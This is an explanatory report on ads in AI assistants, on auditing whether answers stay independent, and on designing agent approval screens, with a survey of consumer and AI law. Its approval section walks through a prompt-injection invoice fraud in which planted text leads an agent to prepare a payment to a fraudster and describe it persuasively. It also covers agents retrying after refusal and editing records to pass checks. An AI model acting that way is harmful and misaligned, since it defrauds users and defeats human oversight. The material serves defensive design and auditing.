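The researchers couldn't say why this happened. One possible explanation is advertisers' interest in particular areas, since the researchers based the accounts on neighborhood demographics and OpenAI says its ad system uses general location. The simulated users' conversations may also have differed. The audit found no significant relationship with race, but the sample was too small to rule one out.

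The ads were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text", which supports OpenAI's description of its ad format at the time. The result predates the image-generation test and doesn't cover it.

### Why separate ads don't prove independent answers

An ad can sit in its own box while the answer above it favors the same company. SE Ranking looked for this overlap and found that for 96% of the ads, the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. Search Engine Land reports that the answers mentioned the advertiser's brand 4.4% of the time. According to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026), answers cited the advertiser in 11.5% of placements in Google's AI Mode, compared with 3.6% in ChatGPT.

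These low rates suggest that buying an ad doesn't routinely get a company into the answer. They don't show that ads have no effect, because nobody knows how often the same brands would have come up without them. If the answer would have mentioned them only 2% of the time, then 4.4% would be a sign of influence. Google's higher rate doesn't show that it favors advertisers either, because a more accurate ad system would choose companies that are relevant to the question, and a good answer would cite those companies too.

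Answer independence can also fail with no advertiser involved. A company could train its model to turn conversations toward shopping, where it sells more ads, without favoring any brand. NYU Stern's center points out that users can't detect such changes without access to the training data or fine-tuning process.

### How to test answer independence

The simplest test uses paired accounts. OpenAI lets people on the Free plan turn ads off in return for fewer messages and features, so an auditor can create a set of similar accounts and turn ads off in a random half. The auditor then asks every account the same questions at the same time and compares how often each group's answers name advertisers. Temporary Chats won't work because they never show ads. The auditor also has to confirm that both groups get the same model and search tools.

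Some accounts should be exact duplicates, because answers vary even when the accounts are the same. Pouryousef and colleagues cite an earlier audit of Google search that used identical control accounts and attributed differences in 11.7% of results to personalization.

The test needs a lot of answers. With a typical brand-mention rate of 4.4%, the rule of thumb for comparing two groups gives

*n* ≈ 16 × 0.044 × 0.956 / 0.01² ≈ 6,700

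answers per group to detect a difference of one percentage point. Choosing questions where the advertiser is a plausible recommendation would raise the rate and make a large effect easier to find.

Paired accounts can show whether displaying ads changes the answers a user gets. But if the model has learned to favor advertisers, both groups will get the same biased answers and the test will miss the bias. An auditor could partly address this by buying ads for a real product in randomly chosen weeks and tracking how often ChatGPT recommends it. Self-service ad buying makes this practical. However, a small campaign may not be treated like a large client's, and an effect of training could take months to appear and then outlast the campaign.

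*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes broader limits on outside audits, including the difficulty of building a representative sample. Simulated accounts also poorly represent someone with two years of saved chats.

OpenAI could answer some of these questions by giving an independent auditor its logs for a random sample of conversations. The auditor could see everything the model read before it answered, and check whether any of it came from the ad system. Information is supposed to flow only from the chat to the ad system, which may use the conversation, including the model's responses, to choose an ad.

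Logs would still not show changes made in training. To look for those, an auditor would need earlier and later versions of the model, and the data and goals used to train it in between. She could ask both versions the same questions and check whether advertisers gained more than similar companies that don't advertise. A public record of ads, which EU law will require from OpenAI in January, would help her choose the companies and dates. OpenAI's promise of answer independence fits the available evidence, but it will remain unverified until someone outside the company gets this access.

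### Detecting ads woven into prose

If an operator puts promotion in the answer itself rather than in a separate box, a detector has to work from the wording. Heineking and colleagues trained seven detectors on a public collection of answers from Brave Search, Microsoft Copilot, Perplexity and YouChat. The collection contains 30,731 ordinary answers and 13,996 in which language models had inserted an ad for a real product or service.

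Three of the detectors compare neighboring sentences to check, in effect, whether the second belongs after the first. Two others label each word as part of the product's name, the advertiser's name, other ad text, or none of these. The last two are simpler programs that classify one sentence at a time from its words. They need much less computing power, so they would suit an ad blocker on a phone.

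The researchers then played the part of advertisers trying to get past a blocker. They wrote prompts for ads that were either overt or covert and appealed either to emotion or to reason. They also generated each type with newer models. Covert ads with rational reasons were the hardest to catch. In an answer to the joiner, such an ad might mention one package among several and add that it includes payroll. The table shows the share of ads that five of the detectors caught:

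| Detector | Ads like those in training | Covert, rational ads from similar models | Covert, rational ads from newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, labels words | 99.8% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| BERT, labels words | 98.3% | 94.3% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, judges sentence pairs | 97.7% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| MPNet, judges sentence pairs | 92.6% | 65.1% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, judges single sentences | 91.4% | 46.1% | 43.0% |

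The random forest relies on telltale words, so it fails when an advertiser avoids them. The researchers had told the models not to open an inserted ad with stock phrases such as "consider" or "for those". Overt, emotional ads were so easy to recognize that most of the larger detectors caught more of them than of the ads they had trained on.

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common ads are. Nearly a third of the test answers contained an ad. Suppose only 1 in 100 real answers does, and all the ads are covert, rational and from newer models. The published scores imply that the best detector wrongly flags about 0.2% of clean answers and the random forest about 5.3%. In 10,000 answers, the best detector would catch 99 of the 100 ads and raise about 22 false alarms. The random forest would catch 43 and raise about 530 false alarms, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

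Even the best detector is better at flagging an ad than at locating it. On the hardest ads, it identified only about 69% of the product names, advertiser names and other promotional passages. A blocker could therefore warn the joiner that an answer seems to contain an ad, but if it tried to remove the ad, it would often cut the wrong words.

These scores may not carry over to a real product. No public collection of real woven-in ads exists, so the researchers had models insert ads into finished answers, and the detectors may have learned to spot the points of insertion. An auction that shifts the probability of every word would leave no such points. The researchers also tried only general ways of evading detection, whereas a determined advertiser could check each ad against a detector and rewrite the ones it caught. A detector also can't tell who paid, so it may flag sincere praise, and it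 has no ad text to find when an answer leaves out a sponsor's rival.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024), another version of the Michigan chatbot study by Tang and colleagues, recommends monitoring the rate of product placement in assistants' answers. This is a better way to detect influence spread across many answers than checking each answer separately.

### Judging a label

Experiments have found that people often miss labels or get little protection from them, so a label's existence is only the start of a check. The table compares a good label with what OpenAI's documents say about ChatGPT:

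| What to check | What a good label does | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Sits on the paid item, where the user sees both together | A labeled unit below the answer |
| Wording | Uses a plain word such as "Ad" or "Sponsored", in the user's language | "Sponsored", but an ad's language may differ from the conversation's |
| Persistence | Remains when the user scrolls back, copies the text or shares the chat | The settings list past ads, but an image-generation ad disappears when the image is ready |
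| Sponsor's name | Names whoever paid | The advertiser's name and logo |
| Reason shown | Explains why this user got this ad, without extra clicks | In a menu, under "About this ad" |

An advertisement can name its sponsor accurately and still leave users unaware of the sponsor's conflicts of interest. SE Ranking found a comparison site, BestMoney, among ChatGPT's advertisers. If the companies that such a site compares also pay it, users can't tell from its name alone whose products it has a reason to favor.

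A tester should check whether an ad and its label both persist when people reuse an answer. She can copy the answer into an email, have it read aloud, open the chat on another device and share it with a colleague, noting each time whether the ad and the label are still there. If both disappear, the ad can't mislead anyone later, but the user may remember the product and forget that she saw it in an ad. When an agent buys through a tool, the tester should also check that the label appears in the approval request.

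The tester should also ask the assistant about the ad. Some participants in the Michigan study told the chatbot to stop showing ads, so the researchers suggest building ad controls into the conversation. This is harder in ChatGPT because it keeps ads separate from answers. If the joiner types "was that an ad?", the model can't see the ad she means unless she has shared it. It should tell her so and point her to the ad's menu, because a confident "no" would contradict the label.

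## Designing approval requests that people can judge

Before an agent pays a bill or deletes a file, it usually asks a person for permission by showing a short description of the action and a button to approve it. This protects the person only if they can tell a good request from a bad one. The agent usually writes the description from the same context that led it to propose the action, so anyone who gets false content into that context can influence both the proposal and its description.

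### How a forged invoice becomes an approved payment

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats against agents, includes a scenario called "AI-Powered Invoice Fraud". An attacker plants instructions in content that a business assistant reads, and the assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's. The user trusts the answer and wires the money. If the joiner has an agent that can prepare payments, a similar fraud could go like this:

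1. A fraudster sends a forged version of the £1,840 timber invoice, for oak boards she really did order, with the new account ending in 4471. Planted text tells the agent that the payment is urgent.
2. The agent reads the invoice, finds the matching order in her records and prepares a payment to the new account.
3. The agent asks for her approval. It explains that the invoice matches her order, that the supplier has changed banks, and that paying today will avoid a late delivery.
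4. She recognizes the order and the amount, and approves.
5. The bank receives an ordinary payment from an authorized customer, and the log shows that she approved it.

The explanation in step 3 is persuasive because much of it is true. The order and the amount match her own records. The new account and the deadline come only from the fraudster, but the agent presents everything in the same confident tone.

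According to Kaspersky's *AI agents in your organization* (2026), the person in such cases is the "final executor" of the attack, which makes the fraud harder to investigate. In its example, a compromised support agent mentions real ticket numbers to win a new employee's trust, then persuades her to hand over her login details.

In OWASP's version, the user makes the transfer herself, so no approval screen in the assistant could have protected her. The firm therefore needs to check every payment to a new account, whether a person or an agent starts it.

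### How often people approve bad requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command.

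Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The article doesn't report whether the timing was random, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers weren't risking their own projects, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these prompts with auto mode. In this mode, a separate program reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems.

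Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only six that it missed, so adding human review would have raised the rate to 89.6%.

That comparison favors automation for commands that look dangerous. A supplier payment looks ordinary, and neither a person nor a program can tell from the invoice alone who owns the account ending in 4471. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

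People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a randomized study of agents that went beyond their task. Participants who decided each request separately approved 40% of the overreaching actions. They may have been more cautious because each of them saw seven such actions, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

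Many users avoid approval prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of the reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt hadn't told the user enough to decide.

People can approve a high proportion of an agent's actions and still be supervising it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt agents more often.

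### Asking less often about more important actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a system that requires five approvals a day with one that requires 500. By the three-hundredth request, the reviewer may be approving out of habit, so the system that requires more approvals can let more bad actions through.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the joiner reads 10% of her agent's requests and recognizes half of the bad ones she reads. If she is equally likely to read good and bad requests, she stops

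0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

of the bad ones. If the agent asks only about consequential actions, and she reads 90% of those requests, she stops

0.90 × 0.50 = 45%

Better explanations could not achieve this if she still read only 10% of the requests. Even if she recognized every bad request she read, she would stop only 10% of the bad ones.

The 45% figure holds only if every bad action still produces a request. In practice, the filter that selects actions for approval will miss some. If it sends her 80% of the bad actions and lets the rest run, she stops 0.80 × 0.45 = 36% of all bad actions. If it sends her fewer than one in nine, she stops less than the original 5%.

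OWASP's guide recommends automating low-risk approvals, sorting the rest by risk, capping the number of notifications and sharing the work among reviewers. It also recommends requiring explicit approval when an agent uses a tool for financial, medical or administrative tasks. The guide gives no results from testing these recommendations.

Letting users write the filter may not work. In an early sample of 94 participants from the overreach study, permission policies that users wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the 95% range is wide (10 to 40 points), but the study's main result was similar.

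An operator should therefore write the basic rules using facts that software can check, such as whether a payment goes to a new account or a file leaves the company. The agent's own risk rating is a poor basis, because planted text could lead the agent to rate the timber payment as routine.

Another way to ask less often is to have people approve a whole plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they want something done differently, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are better at spotting danger in a plan. People also approve a plan before the agent has read everything it will act on. The joiner could sensibly approve a plan to pay this week's bills before the agent opens the forged invoice.

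### Whether explanations help

OWASP recommends AI-assisted summaries to help reviewers decide faster and with better information. But a summary can also be the "fake explainability" that Sotiropoulos warns about. Cycode, a security vendor, recommends showing reviewers the raw action instead of the agent's summary, because otherwise the agent controls the information they use to decide.

Raw actions can be just as hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code is in that file. The raw payment request would show the joiner an account number and an amount, but not that the account is new. Software can also misrepresent an action, so that the agent does something other than what the person approved.

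Software practitioners often rely on logs and records of an agent's reasoning, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that more transparency did not always make oversight easier. The paper suggests showing users important actions, unexpected behavior and the resources the agent used.

Nobody seems to have run a controlled test of whether people approve fewer bad requests with the agent's explanation or without it. Explanations of AI advice help most when the advice is easy to check, so a better request would show what the action will do, next to facts the approver can compare it with.

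### Showing where each fact came from

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. In the joiner's case, it is in her supplier records. A better request could look like this:

| Detail | Source | What her records show |
|---|---|---|
| £1,840 for oak boards | Today's email | Matches her order |
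| Account ending in 4471 | Today's email | **Does not match.** Earlier payments went to an account ending in 2086 |
| Payment due today | Today's email | **Does not match.** The agreed date is June 30 |

The approval software should fill in the last column by looking up the records without going through the agent. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack on an invoice agent through the descriptions of its tools. The agent has access to a company's list of approved vendors, and in such an attack it could misreport the list even if the list was accurate.

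Even a direct lookup fails if the agent can edit the record. The agent could ask on Monday to update a supplier's details, then ask on Tuesday to pay the new account, which would now match the record. Each request might look routine, so the screen should show when the account number last changed and what prompted the change.

Snyk recommends one-click access to the original evidence, because people are more likely to make a check that takes five seconds than one that takes 20 minutes. It also warns that labels such as "Low" risk and green checkmarks can imply guarantees that don't exist. Kaspersky, by contrast, recommends risk indicators and confidence alerts. These could help if they come from checkable facts, such as "first payment to this account", but a confidence score from the deceived agent would add to the deception.

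For the riskiest actions, the software can require more than a click. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to the user, who can change the details or add information before the action runs. The joiner's software could ask her to enter the last four digits of the supplier's account from an old invoice. She would enter 2086, and the software would stop the payment because the account in the request ends in 4471.

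### Confirming through a second channel and waiting

If a supplier really has changed banks, the old records will be out of date and the software will raise a false alarm. The joiner then needs confirmation from someone other than the agent or whoever sent the invoice. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, recommends never changing payment details on the basis of an email or chat message alone, and having the approver confirm the change through a separate channel.

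As with a suspicious summary, she should call the supplier at the number on an earlier invoice. An incoming call that seems to be from the supplier isn't enough. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* notes that fraudsters have used fake audio and video to get employees to move millions.

Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* similarly advises against approving a high-impact action based on a single agent response. Asking a second agent helps little if its only information is the same invoice.

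A cooling-off period holds the action for a set time after approval. For example, the software could hold the first payment to any new account for 24 hours. The delay removes the pressure of a false deadline, but it works only if someone uses the time to check the request. NHIMG notes that companies often learn of invoice fraud days after the payment has cleared, when the supplier denies asking for the change. The software should therefore use the delay to contact the supplier at the address already on file.

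A cooling-off period also delays genuine urgent payments, so it needs an exception that a second person can approve. Cooling-off periods and second-channel checks address the two false claims in the timber invoice, but nobody seems to have published a test of either for agents' requests.

### Refusals, logs and reversal

Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. One user interviewed in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests. The agent then tried another approach, and the user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. If the joiner refuses the timber payment, the software should block every payment to that account until she lifts the block. Otherwise the agent might try again through a different payment service.

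OWASP recommends keeping logs that nobody can alter and flagging high-risk actions that a reviewer first denied and later approved under suspicious conditions. Cycode adds that the log should record what the screen displayed as well as what the agent did. Otherwise, an investigator couldn't tell whether the joiner had ignored a warning or never seen one.

An ordinary log also doesn't show whether someone reviewed a request carefully or clicked by reflex. Snyk therefore suggests recording how long the reviewer spent and whether she opened the original evidence. These are imperfect signs of care, and staff may learn to open a document without reading it.

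The operator should make actions reversible where possible, so that a mistaken approval does less damage. An agent can move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, or save an email as a draft instead of sending it. A bank transfer may be impossible to recover once the money has left the receiving account, so the main checks have to come before payment.

### Testing an approval screen

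An operator can measure whether its approval screen works by adapting Anthropic's experiment:

1. Add harmless test requests that contain a realistic problem, such as a changed account number. Make sure that approving one does nothing.
2. Put them at random points in the day, among the usual number of ordinary requests.
3. Randomly assign reviewers to the old screen or the new one.
4. Count how many bad requests each group stops and how many good ones it refuses. A screen that makes people refuse everything is no use.
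5. Ask reviewers who stopped a bad request what was wrong with it, to separate recognition from lucky refusals.

If the new screen raised the share of bad requests stopped from 5% to 45%, about 20 test requests per group would be enough to detect the change, by the rule of thumb for comparing two groups. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 300 per group. The joiner's firm could never collect that many, so the company that sells her the agent should run the test and publish the results.

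## Applying consumer, advertising and AI law

Several of the practices these tests can uncover may also be illegal. To find out, a legal adviser would ask whether anyone had a commercial interest in the assistant's answer, whether the user learned of it, whether the answer would mislead an ordinary person, and who is responsible.

Most of the relevant law is older than AI assistants. In the United States, the main rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The FTC enforces it. The EU's counterpart is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which member states have written into their national laws. It covers misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive selling, and it applies to companies outside the EU that sell to people there. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026),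 a proposal to replace the directive, calls it a "general safety net".

The directive protects only people buying for private purposes, such as the joiner when she asks the assistant for a bicycle for herself. When she chooses accounting software for her firm, she counts as a trader and has to rely on a separate directive on misleading advertising to businesses, which gives her less protection. The distinction matters less in the United States, where the FTC also protects small businesses under Section 5.

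### Finding the commercial interest

The FTC's EndorsementGuides call a link between a seller and whoever recommends its product a "material connection" if people wouldn't expect the link and it could affect how much they trust the recommendation. The link can be a payment, a commission, a free product or part-ownership. EU law also recognizes indirect payment, such as a higher commission in return for a better position in a ranking.

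Ordinary commissions are a harder case. If a bicycle shop pays every website the same 5% commission on sales, a site has no reason to favor one of the shop's bicycles over another at the same price, but it has a reason to favor the shop over rivals that pay nothing. Under the FTC's guides, the site should disclose the commission whether or not it favors the shop. The EU's specific ban on hidden paid rankings applies only if the payment buys a higher position, though a site that hides its commission may still break the directive's general rules.

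An operator has a commercial interest in promoting its own product even when nobody pays it to do so. People expect a shop's assistant to recommend the shop's goods, but they may not expect a general assistant to recommend its operator's products.

Contracts and payment records can prove the financial interest. Testing the assistant with and without the sponsor's cue can show whether the cue changed the answer. A regulator may not need that test, because hiding a paid connection can be deceptive even if the assistant would have recommended the same product without it. The user might have given the advice less weight if they had known about the connection.

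### What counts as disclosure

The FTC requires disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous". Under its Endorsement Guides, a disclosure must be difficult to miss and easy for ordinary people to understand, and an online disclosure should be unavoidable. A sentence in the terms of service fails this standard, and so does a label that the user sees only after opening a menu.

The FTC also has a 2015 policy statement on native advertising, which is paid material designed to look like the content around it. Under that statement, such an ad is deceptive if its format misleads people about who is behind it, even when every claim in it is true. A sponsor's product included in an assistant's answer closely fits this description.

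LendEDU, a site that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed in 2020 to pay a $350,000 penalty for telling readers that its rankings were objective while selling the higher places. In a 2023 post about chatbots, FTC staff wrote that AI output should clearly separate paid material from the rest. Staff posts don't bind courts, but this advice follows from the older rules.

The EU directive has a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Since 2022 the list has included showing search results without clearly disclosing paid ads or payments for a higher ranking. A company can also break the directive by hiding the commercial purpose of what it shows people, if this is likely to lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise make.

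Article 26 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is more specific, requiring each ad to show that it is an ad, whom it promotes and, if different, who paid for it. The ad must also give users easy access to the main reasons they are seeing it and explain how to change them. Some of the elements that Pouryousef and colleagues looked for in tool results come from these rules. But Article 26 applies to "online platforms", meaning services that store and publish material for their users. Many tool servers only return their owner's data, so they would probably fall outside it.

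### Whether an ordinary user would be misled

Under Section 5, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone, so Wu and colleagues' difficulty in establishing a model's intent would not block a case. The EU directive has a similar test based on the "average consumer", who is reasonably well informed and observant. Practices on the directive's blacklist are illegal whether or not they meet this test.

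Experiments on users can therefore become legal evidence. If half the users miss a label, as in the Michigan chatbot study, a company will struggle to argue that the label was hard to miss.

An operator takes a legal risk if it tells users that advertisers never influence its answers and this is false, because the regulator can prosecute the false statement itself. Without that promise, the regulator has to argue that users reasonably took the answers to be impartial.

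The EU's AI Act has a much higher threshold. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, but only if the technique impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Paying £8 a month too much for accounting software would hardly count as significant harm. An assistant that steers someone who can't pay her rent toward a payday loan comes closer, because Article 5 separately bans exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation, though that ban also requires significant harm. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

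Article 50 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The joiner already knows she is using one, but she doesn't know whether somebody paid for the recommendation, and Article 50 doesn't cover that.

### State laws and the inquiry into OpenAI

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of Section 5, and a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money. State attorneys general can often seek penalties under their states' consumer-protection laws, so they may be the more immediate risk for an operator.

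Some states have added AI laws that, like Article 50, are mainly about whether people know that something is artificial. Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to sell something while deceiving people about whether it is a bot. Maine passed a similar disclosure law for chatbots in 2025. New York requires advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers.

Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots addresses hidden sponsors more directly. These chatbots must clearly label ads and disclose any business relationship behind them. The company also can't use what a person types to choose which ads to show them. If this last rule covered general assistants, it would ban the way ChatGPT matches ads to conversations.

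On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of a group of states, according to Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The report relies on one unnamed source, who said the subpoena covers documents on subjects including advertising, user engagement, health data, and the treatment of minors and older people. The Next Web (2026) reports that the group includes 42 attorneys general.

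Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the probe and said the company was cooperating. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general the next day and had received no replies when it published its story, which PBS ran as *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*. In its statement, OpenAI said it had "disallowed advertising that targets kids".

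A subpoena is a demand for documents and doesn't mean that the states have found wrongdoing. It could still matter a great deal for answer independence, because investigators can demand internal records that outside auditors can't get. The reports don't say whether the states have asked for records of how ads affect answers.

The inquiry is separate from Florida's June 1 lawsuit, which accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, according to HNGN's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General Over ChatGPT Ads* (2026).

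### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The EU has gone further in regulating ChatGPT's ads. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA. Constantin reports that it had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service poses to society, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. According to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 28 services now have this status or the equivalent one for platforms.

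OpenAI will have to publish a searchable record covering a year of ads, including who advertised, when each ad ran, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people it reached. It must also pay for a yearly independent audit and give approved researchers access to data for studying risks to society. The ad record won't include ChatGPT's answers, so no one can tell from the record alone whether an advertiser influenced them.

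Constantin points out that classifying ChatGPT as a "search engine" rather than a "platform" has the side effect of taking it outside the DSA's ban on targeting ads with sensitive personal data, which applies only to platforms. The labeling rules, also in Article 26, have the same limit. On a literal reading, the DSA requires OpenAI to publish a record of its ads, but the duty to label them comes from the older directive. Some parts of ChatGPT, such as its store of user-made assistants, might still count as a platform.

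Constantin reports that the Commission chose the category to avoid giving OpenAI a liability shield for its own output. Services that only host other people's material get that shield, but it would fit badly with a model that writes the answers itself.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on November 11, 2026. It would turn the unfair-practices directive into a regulation that applies directly in all member states and add rules for software that makes contracts on a consumer's behalf. *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (Legal 500, 2026), by two lawyers at William Fry, describes how these changes would work.

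On first use, the consumer would have to choose whether to confirm every contract, confirm only some, such as those above a set price, or let the agent buy alone. She could change this choice at any time. But if the agent's provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation, whatever she had chosen. If she had let it buy alone, a subscription-funded agent could order a bicycle pump without asking, unless its provider also earned a commission on the pump.

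Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* that the rules could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed instructions, and that an agent remains covered even if the user approves every purchase. The duty to disclose is meant to stop agents from becoming what Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, calls "double agents". Busch praises the proposal, but he is not an outsider. MLex's *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says* (2025) reports that he had called for rules on AI agents in a 2025 paper, and the Commission's impact assessment draws on his work.

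The agent rules leave three gaps that matter here:

- They cover software that can make contracts. An assistant that only recommends a product would fall under the general rules on misleading practices.
- The duty to ask applies when the agent's provider gets the payment or has the conflict. If only the owner of a shopping tool earns the commission, the agent might not have to stop.
- They exclude financial services, so the payday loans in Wu and colleagues' test would be outside them.

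Breaking any of the new digital rules would count as unfair without further proof, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). In some cross-border cases, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text of the Digital Fairness Act. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the Act would protect consumers well enough when they use AI agents. On the current timetable, it would apply in full by 2030, according to *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026).

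| EU rule | What it adds for assistants | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair-practices directive | Bans hidden commercial intent and undisclosed paid rankings | Now |
| DSA, Article 26 | Requires a label, a sponsor's name and targeting details on each platform ad | Since February 2024 |
| DSA, very large search engines | Requires an ad record, risk assessments and audits | By January 2027 for ChatGPT |
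| AI Act, Article 5 | Bans manipulation likely to cause significant harm | Since February 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires companies to tell people they are dealing with AI | Since August 2, 2026 |
| Digital Fairness Act | Would require agents with a conflict of interest to ask before buying | Proposal; 12 months after it enters into force |

### Guidance in the United Kingdom

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance on AI agents on March 9, 2026. The law firm Ashurst explains that consumer law applies the same way whether a person or an AI system misleads the customer, and that fines can reach 10% of a company's global turnover. According to Cripps' *Agentic AI and consumers*, the guidance isn't law, but it indicates what the regulator expects.

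Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) reports that comparison services should disclose how much of the market they cover, how they rank results and what links they have with suppliers. When an assistant compares products, a statement of market coverage would help users notice when a rival product is missing from the comparison table.

CMS's *AI shopping agents* warns that agents that earn a share of sales could also use familiar pressure tactics when they ask the user to approve a purchase, such as showing a false countdown next to the button that authorizes it.

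### Who is responsible

The operator is usually the easiest party to hold responsible, because it runs the service. It is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Advertisers are liable for false claims in their ads and can share liability for hidden promotion they paid for. The liability of a provider that only supplies the model is less clear. In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, of giving customers the means to produce fake reviews, but it set aside the resulting order in December 2025. A provider that trains its model to favor a sponsor would be in a weaker legal position than Rytr, because it would have created the bias itself.

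In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent. The court held that, on the evidence so far, the user who directed the agent was the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling was about unauthorized computer access, so it doesn't make users responsible for advertising hidden from them.

The table applies these rules to four cases, assuming that the user is a consumer:

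| Case | Fairly settled | Still argued | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A labeled ad below an answer | It is generally lawful if the ad is truthful and people can easily see and understand the label | Whether a label that many users miss is clear enough, and whether DSA Article 26 covers ChatGPT | The advertiser for its claims, the operator for the label |
| A sponsor favored through the system prompt | Passing off a paid ranking as impartial is deceptive in the US, and the EU bans undisclosed paid rankings in search results | Whether one recommendation in a chat counts as a search result | The operator, and the sponsor if it paid for hidden promotion |
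| A company planting a memory | A button that promises only a summary but also saves a promotion misleads people about what it does | Whether this also breaks computer-misuse laws, and whether the operator must block it | The company behind the link, and possibly the operator |
| An unlabeled affiliate link in a tool result | Anyone who recommends products to US consumers for a commission should disclose it | Whether a server owner is recommending anything to consumers if only a model reads the result | The server owner, and the operator if it shares the commission or knows of it |

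In the memory case, the operator's responsibility depends partly on what it knew. A US appeals court confirmed in 2015 that the FTC can treat poor data security as an unfair practice. An operator that has read Microsoft's findings and still lets links write to memory without confirmation would be harder to defend than one hit by a new attack.

Who is to blame in the affiliate case depends on where the disclosure was lost. If the server labeled the item and the assistant left out the label, the operator is the obvious party to blame. If the server never labeled it, the operator can say it didn't know, but that excuse is weaker when the link contains an affiliate code that software could have recognized.

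### The dispute over stricter duties

Some proposed reforms would restrict the influence itself, because disclosure protects people unevenly. The broadest is a user-first duty, which would require an assistant's operator to put the user's interests ahead of its own and its sponsors'. Under EU law, financial advisers who call themselves independent already can't keep commissions from the companies whose products they recommend. The argument for assistants is similar, since users rely on them for choices they can't easily check.

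The objection to removing sponsors is that somebody has to pay for the advice. OpenAI argues that ads let it serve more people than subscriptions alone could. Britain's experience with financial advice lends the objection some support. Britain banned most commissions on new investment advice in 2013, and two years later the government opened a review of why many people with modest savings were going without advice. The ban may not have been the main cause, but an assistant that loses its sponsors could also end up available only to paying customers.

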